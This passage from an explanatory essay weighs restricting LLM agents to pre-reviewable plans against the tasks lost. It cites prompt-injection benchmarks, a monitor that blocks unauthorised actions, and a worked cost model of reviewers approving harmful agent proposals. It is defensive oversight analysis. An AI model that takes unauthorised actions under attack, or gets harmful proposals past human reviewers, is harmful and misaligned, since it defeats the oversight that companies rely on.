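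- **SecureClaw** lets the agent choose each step as it works. In *SecureClaw* (2026), it completed 59 of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks, the same number as Progent, while CaMeL completed 29. SecureClaw's own developers adapted the other two systems for the test, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

The smallest loss comes from the monitor that Hossain and colleagues built to supply the facts for their approval screens. It can also block actions by itself. In 120 attacked runs with each of two small models, it cut unauthorised effects from 52 to 6 with one model and from 58 to 7 with the other. The number of harmless runs completed, also out of 120 per model, fell only from 104 to 100 and from 110 to 106. When the monitor's records were incomplete and it blocked all uncertain actions, the share of harmless runs completed dropped to 76.7%.

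SecureClaw and this monitor limit the agent's abilities so little because they let it change its plan as it works. That also prevents anyone from reading the whole plan beforehand, so a company that chooses either one gives up part of the review that the restriction was meant to allow.

### Whether a strict format makes a model reason worse

Forcing a model to write PAY lines might also make it worse at deciding what to pay. In 2024, *Let Me Speak Freely?* by Tam and colleagues reported that models reasoned less well when they had to answer in a format such as JSON, although they did better on some classification tasks. In one of the paper's tests, the model filled in the answer field before the reasoning field, so it gave its answer before working through the problem. The company .txt, which makes software for structured output, replied the same year that with better prompts the strict format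 did at least as well as free-form answers.

Both sides used models that are now obsolete, so the dispute is largely irrelevant today. It still suggests a simple precaution, which is to let the invoice agent reason in ordinary English first and apply the grammar only to the final PAY line. The reasoning needs no review as long as no program acts on it and the clerk doesn't mistake it for the payment. The company can check for any remaining harm by running old bills through its current model with and without the format.

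*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024) reported that agents do better when they can write code than when they must submit one fixed action at a time, with success rates up to 20% higher. A program can repeat an action or pass one tool's result to another without going back to the model each time.

Some recent evidence supports this, though it comes from robots. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra writing programs for simulated robots with the same model controlling them directly, and reports a 14% higher success rate with 65% fewer tokens for the programs. Each agent tried each task only once. The programs could also store earlier results and select which feedback to use, so the gain may not come from the code itself. On a separate robot benchmark, the program-writing agent failed mostly at tight fits and at tasks involving contact it couldn't sense,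 which is roughly what one would expect of a plan that runs without information about what is happening.

If code helps, the company should restrict it instead of banning it. The invoice plan is itself a small program, with a loop and conditions. DrugClaw's use of restricted Python also suggests that a narrow task may need few of a general-purpose language's features.

### Building it and waiting for it

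An agent that works step by step can often learn how a tool behaves by trying it, but a planner has to know beforehand. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of what each tool returns before CaMeL could do reasonably well. Piet and colleagues found that the WebArena shop's search requires percent signs instead of spaces between words, and that the forum requires a special line in every request. Someone has to write these details down and update them when the sites change.

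The work is much greater for computer screens. Foerster and colleagues say that making their planner useful took about as much engineering as building earlier complete agent systems. Its plans average 41 tool calls, compared with 5 for plans that use typed tools.

Planning also takes time and money on each request. ACE took between 11 and 48 seconds and cost between 1 and 55 cents per request, depending on the task and the models. The expensive cases were those with 26 tools, because ACE compares every placeholder in the plan with every installed app. But ACE isn't always slower than other systems. On the simplest tasks, it took 12 seconds with GPT-4.1, while an earlier security system that kept planning as it worked took 39.

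Planning and review are less of a burden when a plan can be reused. The invoice company compiles and reviews its plan once, then runs it every day without a model choosing each step. A company whose requests are all different has to compile and review a new plan for each one.

### Putting both sides in money

To compare the oversight gained with the work lost, a company has to put a price on each. In a hypothetical example, a company gives its agent 10,000 tasks a year, and ten of them each contain a harmful proposal that would cost $5,000 if a reviewer approved it. The restricted agent can still do all ten of these tasks.

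The approval rates come from the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, using the screen with only a short description for the unrestricted agent and the best screen for the restricted one:

1. Reviewers of the unrestricted agent approve 55.0% of the harmful proposals. The expected loss is 10 × 0.550 × $5,000 = $27,500.
2. Reviewers of the restricted agent approve 24.2%, so the expected loss is $12,100. The company saves $15,400.
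3. The restricted agent can't do 19% of the tasks, which is the share of WebArena tasks that need a model to read something. That is 1,900 tasks.
4. Dividing $15,400 by 1,900 gives about $8.11.

If the average lost task is worth more than $8.11, the company would do better without the restriction.

Reviewing the remaining 8,100 tasks at the study's median of 33.2 seconds takes about 75 hours. The quicker review of all 10,000 tasks, at 16.3 seconds each, would have taken about 45 hours, so the restriction adds roughly 29 hours. At an invented wage of $40 an hour, the extra time lowers the break-even point to about $7.49. At the study's rates, reviewers with the better screen would also reject about 470 more of the remaining harmless tasks, and someone would have to resolve those cases.

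The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and leaves out the cost of review:

| Change to the example | Break-even value of a lost task |
|---|---|
| None | $8.11 |
| Unsafe approvals fall by half as much | $4.05 |
| Each harmful approval costs $50,000 | $81.05 |
| The restricted agent loses only 5% of tasks | $30.80 |
| It loses 67%, as with the forum's real interface | $2.30 |

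The second row is probably more accurate than the first. Half of the proposals in the experiment were malicious, compared with one in a thousand here, so reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of the malicious ones, as Anthropic's testers did.

The restriction also shouldn't get credit for the whole $15,400, because Hossain and colleagues changed the screen, not the agent's language. The company could show the better screen to people reviewing an unrestricted agent, stop the same share of harmful proposals and keep all 10,000 tasks.

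A fairer comparison gives both agents the better screen and counts only what the restriction adds. Suppose the format limits the damage from each harmful proposal to $1,000 instead of $5,000. If reviewers approve 24.2% of the harmful proposals, the company saves $9,680, and the break-even value is about $5.09. This comparison relies less on how alert the reviewers are, because the limit also applies to the harmful proposals they miss and saves more when they miss more of them.

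The cost of losing a task depends on how long a person needs to do it. At $40 an hour, $5.09 pays for less than eight minutes of work. Maria could probably find a missing order number in that time, so the restriction makes sense for most of the bills that the invoice plan sends her. A 27-hour software task would cost $1,080 at the same wage, and losing nine of those in a year would cancel the saving.
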